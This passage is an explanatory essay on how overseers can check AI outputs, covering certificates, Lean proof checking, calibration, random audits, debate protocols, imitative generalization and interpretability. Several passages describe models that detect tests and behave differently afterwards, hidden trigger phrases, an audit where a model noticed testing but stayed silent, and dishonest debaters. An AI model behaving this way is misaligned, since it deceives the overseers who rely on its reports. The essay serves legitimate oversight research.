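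- If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.
- If $P(x) \ne f(x)$, the checker rejects with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.

If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to do substantially less work of its own than is needed to compute $f$. Otherwise it could just recompute $f(x)$, perhaps with the same mistake.

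One of their examples checks a program $P$ that decides whether two networks of points joined by lines have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. If $P$ reports that networks $G$ and $H$ match, the checker can run $P$ on further questions to find the relabelling and then test it directly. If $P$ reports that they differ, the checker secretly tosses a coin to pick $G$ or $H$, scrambles the labels of that network, and runs $P$ to see whether the result matches $G$. If $G$ and $H$ do differ, a correct program can always identify which one was picked. But if they match, the scrambled network gives no information about which one was picked, so $P$ can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. This holds even if $P$ is designed to deceive the checker, as long as it has no access to the coin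 toss.

A check for matrix multiplication shows how large the savings can be. Multiplying two tables of $n \times n$ numbers, $A$ and $B$, by the ordinary method takes $n^3$ multiplications. Suppose someone supplies a table $C$ and says that it equals $AB$. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, proposed in the 1970s to pick a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

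Multiplying a table by a column takes $n^2$ multiplications, and the test does this three times. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is $3 \times 10^8$ multiplications, compared with $10^{12}$ for computing the product.

If $C$ is wrong, each test misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose the entry $D_{ij}$ is not zero. The test can pass only if row $i$ of $Dr$ is zero, that is, if

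$$D_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k \ne j} D_{ik}r_k = 0.$$

Once all the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ satisfies this equation. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $C$ has 51 in place of 50, the test catches the error with the columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) but misses it with (0, 0) and (1, 0). Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. For $n = 10{,}000$, these tests take 6 billion multiplications, less than a hundredth of the original work.

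Both checks rely on mathematical structure that most questions lack. No comparable test exists for whether a drug is safe or a translation is faithful. For such questions, the work needed to check an answer depends on whether the overseer has a certificate, can run an experiment, or has only the model's past results.

### Certificates

A certificate is extra material that makes an answer easy to check, such as the relabelling that shows two networks match. In chess, the certificate for a forced mate lists one winning move against each possible reply. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and White has a mate in three. An exhaustive search covers up to $30^5$, or about 24 million, sequences of moves. The certificate needs only one move for White at each turn, so it contains at most $30^2$, or 900, sequences.

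A certificate for a mate in ten could require $30^9$ lines, about 20 trillion. But if White keeps giving check and Black never has more than three legal replies, 19,683 lines are enough. The seven-piece win that takes 1,034 half-moves has no known certificate that a person could read.

Often only one of two opposite answers has a short certificate. A working attack proves that a program has a security flaw. Showing that it has none requires ruling out every attack, which usually takes a mathematical proof about the program.

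Proofs are the most general kind of certificate. For a proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel doesn't have to find the proof, so an ingenious proof takes no more computation to check than a routine one of the same length.

### Checking the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how much the effort of finding an answer can differ from the effort of checking it. OpenAI says its roughly 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A person reading without stopping would need about 740 years to get through them.

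Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares proof checkers, includes a 1.5-gigabyte test file called "navier-stokes-euler", which evidently contains OpenAI's proof and its related result on the Euler equations. Lean's official kernel checks the file in 11.2 minutes of processor time. The fastest alternative takes about 16 seconds, which is 41 times faster. These times are standardised from instruction counts, so actual times may differ somewhat.

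An overseer who distrusts one checker can use another. Of the 36 checkers in the arena, 27 accepted the file, eight declined it or failed to finish, and one, lean4lean, rejected it. The arena counts the rejection as an error by lean4lean, which rejected six other valid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that lean4lean is sensitive to the version of Lean used to build it.

The overseer can check an answer with little effort only if someone else has written the certificate. After the agents found the argument, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean and verify it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates how long this would have taken by hand. An old rule of thumb allows 40 hours to formalize a page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would need 132,800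 hours. Cook concludes that the effort fell by four orders of magnitude, but the 17 hours are elapsed time, not the agents' total work, so the saving may be smaller.

Formal proofs can also be far longer than the originals. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. An extreme example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how the company's Claude agents wrote a Lean version in 11 days, using about six billion tokens. The Lean proof has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for each page of Wiles's paper, though it also proves earlier results that Wiles could cite.

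Human reviewers took two months to find a serious gap in Wiles's first attempt, and Wiles took about another year to fix it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's figure of 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores for compiling the entire formal proof from source. That is about 560 core-hours, much more than the kernel took to check the Navier–Stokes file. Compiling includes work that the kernel doesn't repeat, such as filling in details that the source leaves implicit.

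None of this helps if the proof establishes the wrong statement. If the Lean definition of a smooth force accidentally allowed sudden jumps, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a different theorem. A reader commenting on the Computational Complexity article considers this kind of mistake more likely than a bug in Lean. The overseer therefore has to compare the final statement, and every definition it uses, with the original question. For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* identifies the statements as options C and D in the Clay Institute's description and includes instructions for an independent check.

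An overseer may need to read only a few statements this closely. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems, but the overseer needs to read only the last. A tool called comparator confirmed that this theorem's statement was identical to one in a short reference file and that the proof used no extra axioms. The axiom check matters because a bug outside the kernel, since fixed, could make a nonsensical proof appear valid if it relied on an extra axiom, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed.

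### Predictions that need an experiment

A predicted protein structure has no certificate of this kind. An overseer can easily reject a structure with overlapping atoms or impossible bonds, but a wrong structure can pass those tests. To confirm the prediction, someone has to determine the protein's structure experimentally, which costs around $100,000 on average.

CASP, the prediction contest that AlphaFold 2 entered in 2020, avoids most of this cost by using measurements that laboratories were making anyway. Every two years, its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published yet, so no program can have learned the answers from the archive. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures.

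The main score is the global distance test. The assessors place the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. If these percentages are $P_1$, $P_2$, $P_4$ and $P_8$, then

$$\mathrm{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% would score about 84. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

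CASP tests AlphaFold 2 on a sample of proteins, so it can't show whether a particular new prediction is right. To help users judge each prediction, AlphaFold 2 gives every residue a confidence score. The score estimates lDDT, the comparison of distances between nearby residues that Ahdritz and colleagues also used, but on a scale from 0 to 100. The network learned during training to predict how well it would do on this measure. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores below 50 often mean that part of the chain has no fixed shape.

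Such a score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy that predictions with that score actually achieve. Jumper and colleagues tested this on 10,795 protein chains and found that the best straight-line fit was

$$\text{actual score} = 0.997 \times \text{predicted score} - 1.17.$$

A predicted score of 80 therefore corresponds to an actual score of about 79 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains can differ considerably from that average.

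Calibrated confidence lets an overseer spend money checking the doubtful answers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 predictions. 800 have high confidence and a 2% chance each of a serious error, and the other 200 have low confidence and a 40% chance each. Measuring all of them would cost $100 million. Measuring only the 200 would cost $20 million and catch 80 of the expected 96 errors.

The remaining 16 errors would be hard to find. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions directly with X-ray data and found that even parts predicted with very high confidence sometimes disagreed with it. Calibration on natural proteins is also weak evidence of calibration on unusual ones, such as the heavily mutated chains to which AlphaFold 3 still gave passing confidence scores.

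### Answers with only a track record

A chess engine's rating of +1.2 means that White's advantage is worth somewhat more than a pawn. The true value of the position is a win, a draw or a loss, so no single game can show that +1.2 was correct. An overseer can only check the rating by collecting many positions rated +1.2 and counting how often White won. Recent versions of Stockfish use such results to set the scale, so that +1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine.

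When a radiologist reads a breast scan, a finding of cancer is easier to check than a finding of no cancer. A biopsy can confirm or rule out a suspected cancer within weeks, but doctors can't biopsy every breast that looks healthy, so they learn of a missed cancer only when it appears later.

A Swedish trial therefore judged AI-supported screening by its results in about 106,000 women. For half the women, an AI program scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read it, or two if the risk was high. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. The share found at screening was

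$$\frac{338}{338+82} \approx 80.5\%$$

with AI, and

$$\frac{262}{262+93} \approx 73.8\%$$

without it. False alarms were no more common with AI.

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a 12% difference that was not statistically significant. Since the two groups were similar in size and assigned at random, most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial would have to follow the women for much longer to find out.

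The trial supports a policy of using the AI program alongside radiologists, but it doesn't show whether a particular woman's clear result is correct. The results also come from one version of the program, used in a particular way on a particular population, so a new version or a different hospital may need further evidence.

### What random checks can rule out

A track record limits how often a model fails. Suppose an overseer checks $m$ randomly chosen answers and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^m$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

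$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

With 300 clean checks, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and with 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%.

Random checking becomes expensive when failures have to be very rare. To show that a model fails less than once in a million answers, the overseer needs to check about three million answers and find no failures. At $85 each, these checks would cost $255 million, about four times the cost of repeating Llama 3.1's final training run.

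A model may also have rare failures even if a sample of its answers contains none. If a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are disastrous, checking 3,000 at random has only a 26% chance of finding at least one. Some failures are rare in ordinary use but easy for an attacker to produce, such as those caused by a hidden trigger phrase. A random sample of normal questions will almost never contain the phrase.

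The calculation also assumes that the checked answers are typical. A model that can detect a test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. An overseer can prevent this by giving the model real questions and choosing which answers to check only after it has responded. But if an answer leads straight to an irreversible action, this check comes too late. The overseer needs to check such answers before the action, whatever their average failure rate.

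### Debate as a way to reduce the judge's work

If an answer comes with a long argument, an overseer may not have the resources to check all of it. A second model can help by pointing to the step most likely to be wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this. The theory of debate concerns a judge who lacks computation, but the experiments in which a story was hidden from the judge mainly tested whether a judge can obtain missing information.

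Irving and colleagues showed that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can do only modest work could in principle decide questions that might take exponentially long to solve directly. But the honest debater may need exponential computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols that keep the work manageable for both the judge and the honest debater, even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power.

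In a simple version, the first debater writes out the result of every step of a computation. The second debater repeats the computation and claims that one step is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the final result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest second debater can find it. If every step is right, the judge will see that the objection fails.

Some of the steps may be human judgments. Suppose an answer depends on whether each of 1,000 clinical trials was well run, and an expert needs two hours to assess a trial, so checking them all would take 2,000 hours. In a debate, the first model publishes its 1,000 assessments, the second disputes one, and the expert assesses only that trial, which takes two hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for computations of this kind in which each step has a definite answer, the number of human judgments needed stays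 constant however long the computation is.

Experts don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second protocol allows for partly random judgments. It works well only if small changes in the individual probabilities have a limited effect on the final result. The more sensitive the result, the more judgments the protocol needs.

Both protocols require a procedure that the honest debater can follow and a person could check step by step. They also require an opponent that looks for errors. Two similar models may both overlook a mistake, and debate does not protect the judge if neither raises it.

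### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

A debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. For example, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding a factor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and says that no range contains an actual factor. At least one of these 100 statements is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which may be infeasible. The honest debater can't point to the error, and a judge who examines one range at random will probably find nothing.

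Here the honest debater could present the fast test, but other subjects may have no such shortcut. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments that their opponents knew were wrong but could not refute at any particular point. A judge who rejects every such argument would also reject long arguments that are correct.

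Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then labels the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the smaller claims.

The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the 100 statements a 99% chance of being true. If the chances were independent, all 100 would be true with a probability of only

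$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%,$$

which is too low to establish the claim. To do better, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, and a prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't do this reliably.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, assuming it can find a stable argument. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. A single chain of 100 necessary steps is fragile, since an error of one percentage point in each step can reduce the conclusion's probability from near-certainty to 37%. Several independent lines of evidence are more robust. Some true answers may have no stable argument, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

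### Answers that still have no cheap check

A forecast about a unique event is hard to check in advance. If a model gives a merger a 70% chance of succeeding, either outcome is compatible with the forecast. Advice about effects that take decades to appear is even harder to check, because the model that gave it will be long out of use before anyone can build a track record.

Some generalizations over a large body of text are explicit statistics, such as a statement that 60% of studies using a certain method report an increase. An overseer who has the articles can check a random sample of 1,000 and estimate the true figure to within about three percentage points. At five minutes per article and $85 an hour, this would cost about $7,000. Verifying the model's entire learned rule would take much more work.

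Other generalizations have no explicit form, like the weak links that probably helped language models predict neuroscience results. Suppose such a forecast depends on 1,000 independent cues, each of which multiplies the odds of a result by 1.005. Together they multiply the odds by

$$1.005^{1000} \approx 147.$$

If the correct factor for each cue were 0.999 instead, the combined factor would be about 0.37, and the evidence would favour the opposite result. To check the forecast, an overseer would have to distinguish factors that differ by less than one percent.

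If the odds start even, multiplying them by 1.005 raises the probability of a result from 50% to about 50.12%. Detecting a change that small takes roughly 640,000 relevant articles for a single cue, and many fields have published fewer. A model can do better by estimating all the cues together, but then the evidence for the forecast lies in the combined fit, not in any step a judge could examine.

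Debate doesn't remove the obstacle. One debater could list all 1,000 cues and the other could dispute one, but the judge would have no reliable way to settle the dispute. There may also be no single mistake to find, if the forecast is wrong because many cues are slightly off.

An overseer can check the forecast by running the experiment, but that takes the time and money the forecast was supposed to save. Otherwise the overseer has to rely on the models' record, such as their 81% score on a test using published neuroscience abstracts, and judge whether the new experiment resembles the ones in that test.

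## Passing on to the overseer what the model learned

An overseer who knew what a model had learned about neuroscience could judge its forecasts without training a second model or running the experiments. The developer has already spent the compute on training, so the remaining work is to extract the knowledge from the weights and put it into a form that people can use.

### Being at least as well informed as the model

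In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define success for a system that answers the overseer's questions, such as a debate with a human judge. Roughly, the system is universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation that is sufficiently simpler than itself. A computation here can be a training run together with the model it produces.

A program doesn't state its beliefs, so someone has to ascribe them to it. Suppose a program outputs 1 for a number but would have output 0 if the number had a factor. We can then reasonably say it believes the number is prime. There are many reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs, and $A$ has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any of them would ascribe to $C$. $A$'s beliefs are its answers.

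It would be too strict to require $A$ to be more accurate on every question, because $C$ will sometimes be right by luck. Christiano's condition is about trust instead. Let $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ be $A$'s estimate of a quantity $X$, let $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$ be $C$'s, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the expectations of the person deciding which to trust. Then $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominates $\mathbb{E}^2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

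for every bounded quantity $X$ and every sufficiently simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of estimates. In words, whatever the person learns about the two sets, their best guess for $X$ is the value they expect $A$ to give.

Suppose $A$ gives a bridge a 2% chance of collapsing and $C$ gives it 30%. If $A$ dominates $C$, someone who hears both numbers still believes 2%, because they expect $A$'s estimate to account for anything useful in $C$'s. If hearing the 30% would change their mind, $A$'s estimate leaves out something useful. Similarly, if $C$ designs a computer with a back door that an attacker could use, $A$ must account for the back door in order to dominate $C$.

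No fixed $A$ can dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore writes $A[C]$ and lets $A$'s resources grow with the complexity of $C$, ideally keeping $A$ only slightly ahead of $C$. In the practical version, $A$ also uses $C$ as a hint. The debaters train alongside $C$, share its weights and internal activity, and can cite individual examples from its training data. Wei Dai had suggested giving the overseer access to the data. This version also gives the debaters the results of the computation on that data.

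Christiano doubted that any of his candidates would be universal without further ideas. He worried most about computations that work for no reason anyone can give. If $C$ predicts events in a room by simulating every atom, $A$ has to discover which atoms make up which person before it can use the result. For stranger methods, an argument that the method works could be much longer than the method itself, or might not exist. $A$ would then have to infer the method's reliability from its track record and work out what the method's internal quantities stand for.

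The condition also depends on who is doing the trusting. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he thinks she knows everything he knows.

### Learning the prior

In 2020 Christiano proposed a way for people to benefit from data they could never read. He called it learning the prior, and it later became known as imitative generalization. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains his concern that a network generalizes from its training data according to its own prior, which may be very different from a person's. His proposal has computers search the data but tries to replace the network's prior with a human one.

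Let $D$ be the training data, made up of questions $x$ with known answers $y$, and let $D^*$ be a set of new questions. Let $Z$ be a readable text containing background assumptions, rules and estimates. The procedure has four steps:

1. People look at single examples and judge how likely the answer $y$ would be if everything in $Z$ were true. A network, $f(y \mid x, Z)$, learns to imitate these judgments.
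2. People judge how plausible various texts are before seeing any of $D$. A second network learns to imitate these judgments and supplies $\text{Prior}(Z)$.
3. A computer searches for the best text,

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z \Big(\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)\Big),$$

while people keep judging the new candidates that come up.

4. People use $Z^*$ to answer a random sample of the questions in $D^*$. A third network learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

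By Bayes' rule, $Z^*$ is the text that a person would consider most probable after reading all of $D$, if their judgments were consistent. Nobody has to read all of $D$, because each judgment concerns one example. The third network only has to imitate people on questions drawn from the same set as the ones they answered, while people do the risky generalization from old data to new questions.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrates it with photographs of dogs. Suppose $D$ contains 100 labelled photographs, 50 of huskies on snow and 50 of other breeds on grass. The people judging the photographs don't know what a husky looks like. The table compares three texts, with logarithms to base 2.

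| Text | Prior | Average probability given to the correct label | Log prior | Log probability of 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Huskies look like wolves" | 1 in 8 | 0.95 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −10.4 |
| "It's a husky if the lower half of the picture is white" | 1 in 8,000 | 0.98 | −13.0 | −2.9 | −15.9 |
| No text | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

The second text fits the data best, because snow is easier to recognise than a resemblance to wolves. An ordinary network might well learn the snow rule and then fail on a husky standing on a lawn. This method selects the first text instead, because people find the second so implausible.

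The human prior offers only limited protection, however. Each photograph favours the snow rule by about 0.045 bits, so about 220 photographs with the same coincidence would outweigh the prior. To prevent this, the search would have to find a better text, such as a description of the breed with a note that all these huskies were photographed in winter.

Christiano's and Barnes's descriptions include examples like this one but no experiments. Barnes said in a podcast interview that they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right.

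### How long the text would have to be

For a large model, $Z$ would need to contain a great deal. Christiano's first idea was that it might be much longer than the model, perhaps trillions of words. Another network would produce any part of it on request instead of writing it all out, and debaters would quote the passages relevant to a given question.

He later argued that $Z$ needn't be so long, because a network's weights are already a condensed version of its training data and the overseer only has to match what the weights contain. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store at most about 31.5 gigabytes. At six bytes per word, a plain text of that size would have about 5 billion words and take 40 years to read without stopping. That is still far too long for a person, but much less than the 86,000 years it would take to read the model's training text.

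The search for $Z$ may also take more computation than ordinary training. Learning $f$ for every possible text is harder than learning to predict $y$ from $x$, and the search has to do this while also looking for the best text. Christiano agreed that this was an open problem, but he was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve it unless it turned out to be impossible.

One critic suspected that $f$ would absorb facts about the world, leaving the knowledge in another unreadable network. Christiano replied that $f$ gains nothing from such facts. It learns to predict what a person would answer after reading $Z$, even if that answer is wrong. Facts about the data improve the total score only if they are in $Z$.

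The same critic worried that $Z$ itself could contain patterns that raise the score but that no person understands. Christiano answered that $Z$ will remain readable because its only use is to help people make predictions. This answer is less convincing if the search relies on a network's imitation of people, because a string of nonsense might make $f$ predict the right answers while meaning nothing to a person. Asking people to judge the latest candidates should expose such strings, if they see the relevant passages.

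The method also can't rule out failures too rare to appear in training. Christiano accepted that it guarantees good answers only on average, and that something else would have to deal with these failures.

### Judging a text that nobody can read

A person may need only a few passages of $Z$ to answer a single question, but they have to judge whether the entire text is plausible in order to estimate $\text{Prior}(Z)$. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes estimating the prior as the harder problem.

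Suppose $Z$ contains 10,000 independent statements and a person is 99.9% sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about one in 22,000. If the statements all stand or fall together, the probability is 99.9%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how the statements are related, and a person can consider only a few of them at once.

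It might seem enough to judge the statements in pairs. The following example, of the kind that *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses, shows why it isn't. Someone rolls a four-sided die and makes three statements about the result:

| | First statement | Second statement | Third statement | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Case B | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 1/4 |

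In both cases, each statement is true with probability 1/2, and both statements in any pair are true with probability 1/4. A judge who sees only pairs can't tell the cases apart. A dishonest debater could use the pairs in case A to argue that all three statements might be true, when they can't be.

Dividing $Z$ into separate topics doesn't solve the problem either. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, pointed out that a language model can move from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small changes. Neighbouring sentences in the series are strongly related and the two ends are independent, but there is no natural place to divide the series.

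Irving and Christiano both came to expect that $Z$ would have to resemble the network's own weights, with explanations attached. The overseer would then need to understand the weights, which the readable text was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a small part of what it had learned, and taught them to four of the world's best players.

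When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, $z$. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ among these numbers, so that $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. To find such a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had examined. They then chose the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

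$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ comes from the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ from a worse one. Minimizing this sum sets most of the entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For concepts that a player tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of the network that usually missed AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They kept only those that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder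 and left fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original concepts.

When the student was another network, fifty rounds of training on a small set of well-chosen positions brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. It also learned faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

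| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%). In one of the first puzzles, one grandmaster developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles for this concept and found it in two of the four new ones.

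Another concept involved giving up material for space. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards. The researchers conclude that this player probably didn't learn the concept.

The gains are encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other AlphaZero positions. Some of the improvement may come from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the last phase. The fourth player improved by one puzzle.

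The results are modestly useful for oversight. A player who finds AlphaZero's move in fewer than half of these puzzles can't reliably judge its play. The method also selected the concepts that were easiest to teach and left out any that don't correspond to a single direction, so it is unknown how much of the rest people could learn.

### Reading knowledge out of the weights in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained network. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been more tractable.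 Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translation, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems.

An older measurement suggests how much an explanation can leave out. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when this version replaces the original activity at one layer, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. By this measure, the features lose most of what the model gained from the additional training compute.

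Anthropic's newer tools produce sentences instead of lists of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. The first turns internal activity into a written description, and the second is used to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activity.

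During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't say so in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that had the descriptions did better than those that didn't, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

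This resembles the search for $Z$, except that another network evaluates the descriptions and there is no human prior. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that gives ordinary words unusual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is evidence that they are useful but doesn't guarantee that any particular description is true.

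Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses. In the earlier question about the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, that result would be 86. An overseer who could see it would know more about how the model reached "radon", even if the model wrote out no reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, which makes such tools more urgent.

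An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several common interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

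Some researchers think a complete account is closer than this suggests. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron (a single computing unit), partly because of a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata now thinks people can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

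Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. Neurons they selected for this generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. In another test, most methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

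The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has about 2.3 million neurons. Even if every neuron were understandable, an expert spending one minute on each would need 38,000 hours, which would cost $3.2 million at $85 an hour. A large company could afford that, but the expert would still have to find out how the neurons work together, and they form 2.6 trillion pairs.

### Spending the overseer's compute on understanding

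The overseer can use computers for this work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate how often a model will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in a test. In one ARC researcher's plan, a program monitors the training run and records each new piece of structure as it forms in the weights. A second program uses these records as advice when it estimates the model's failure rate from the weights. Developers then train the model to lower that estimate.

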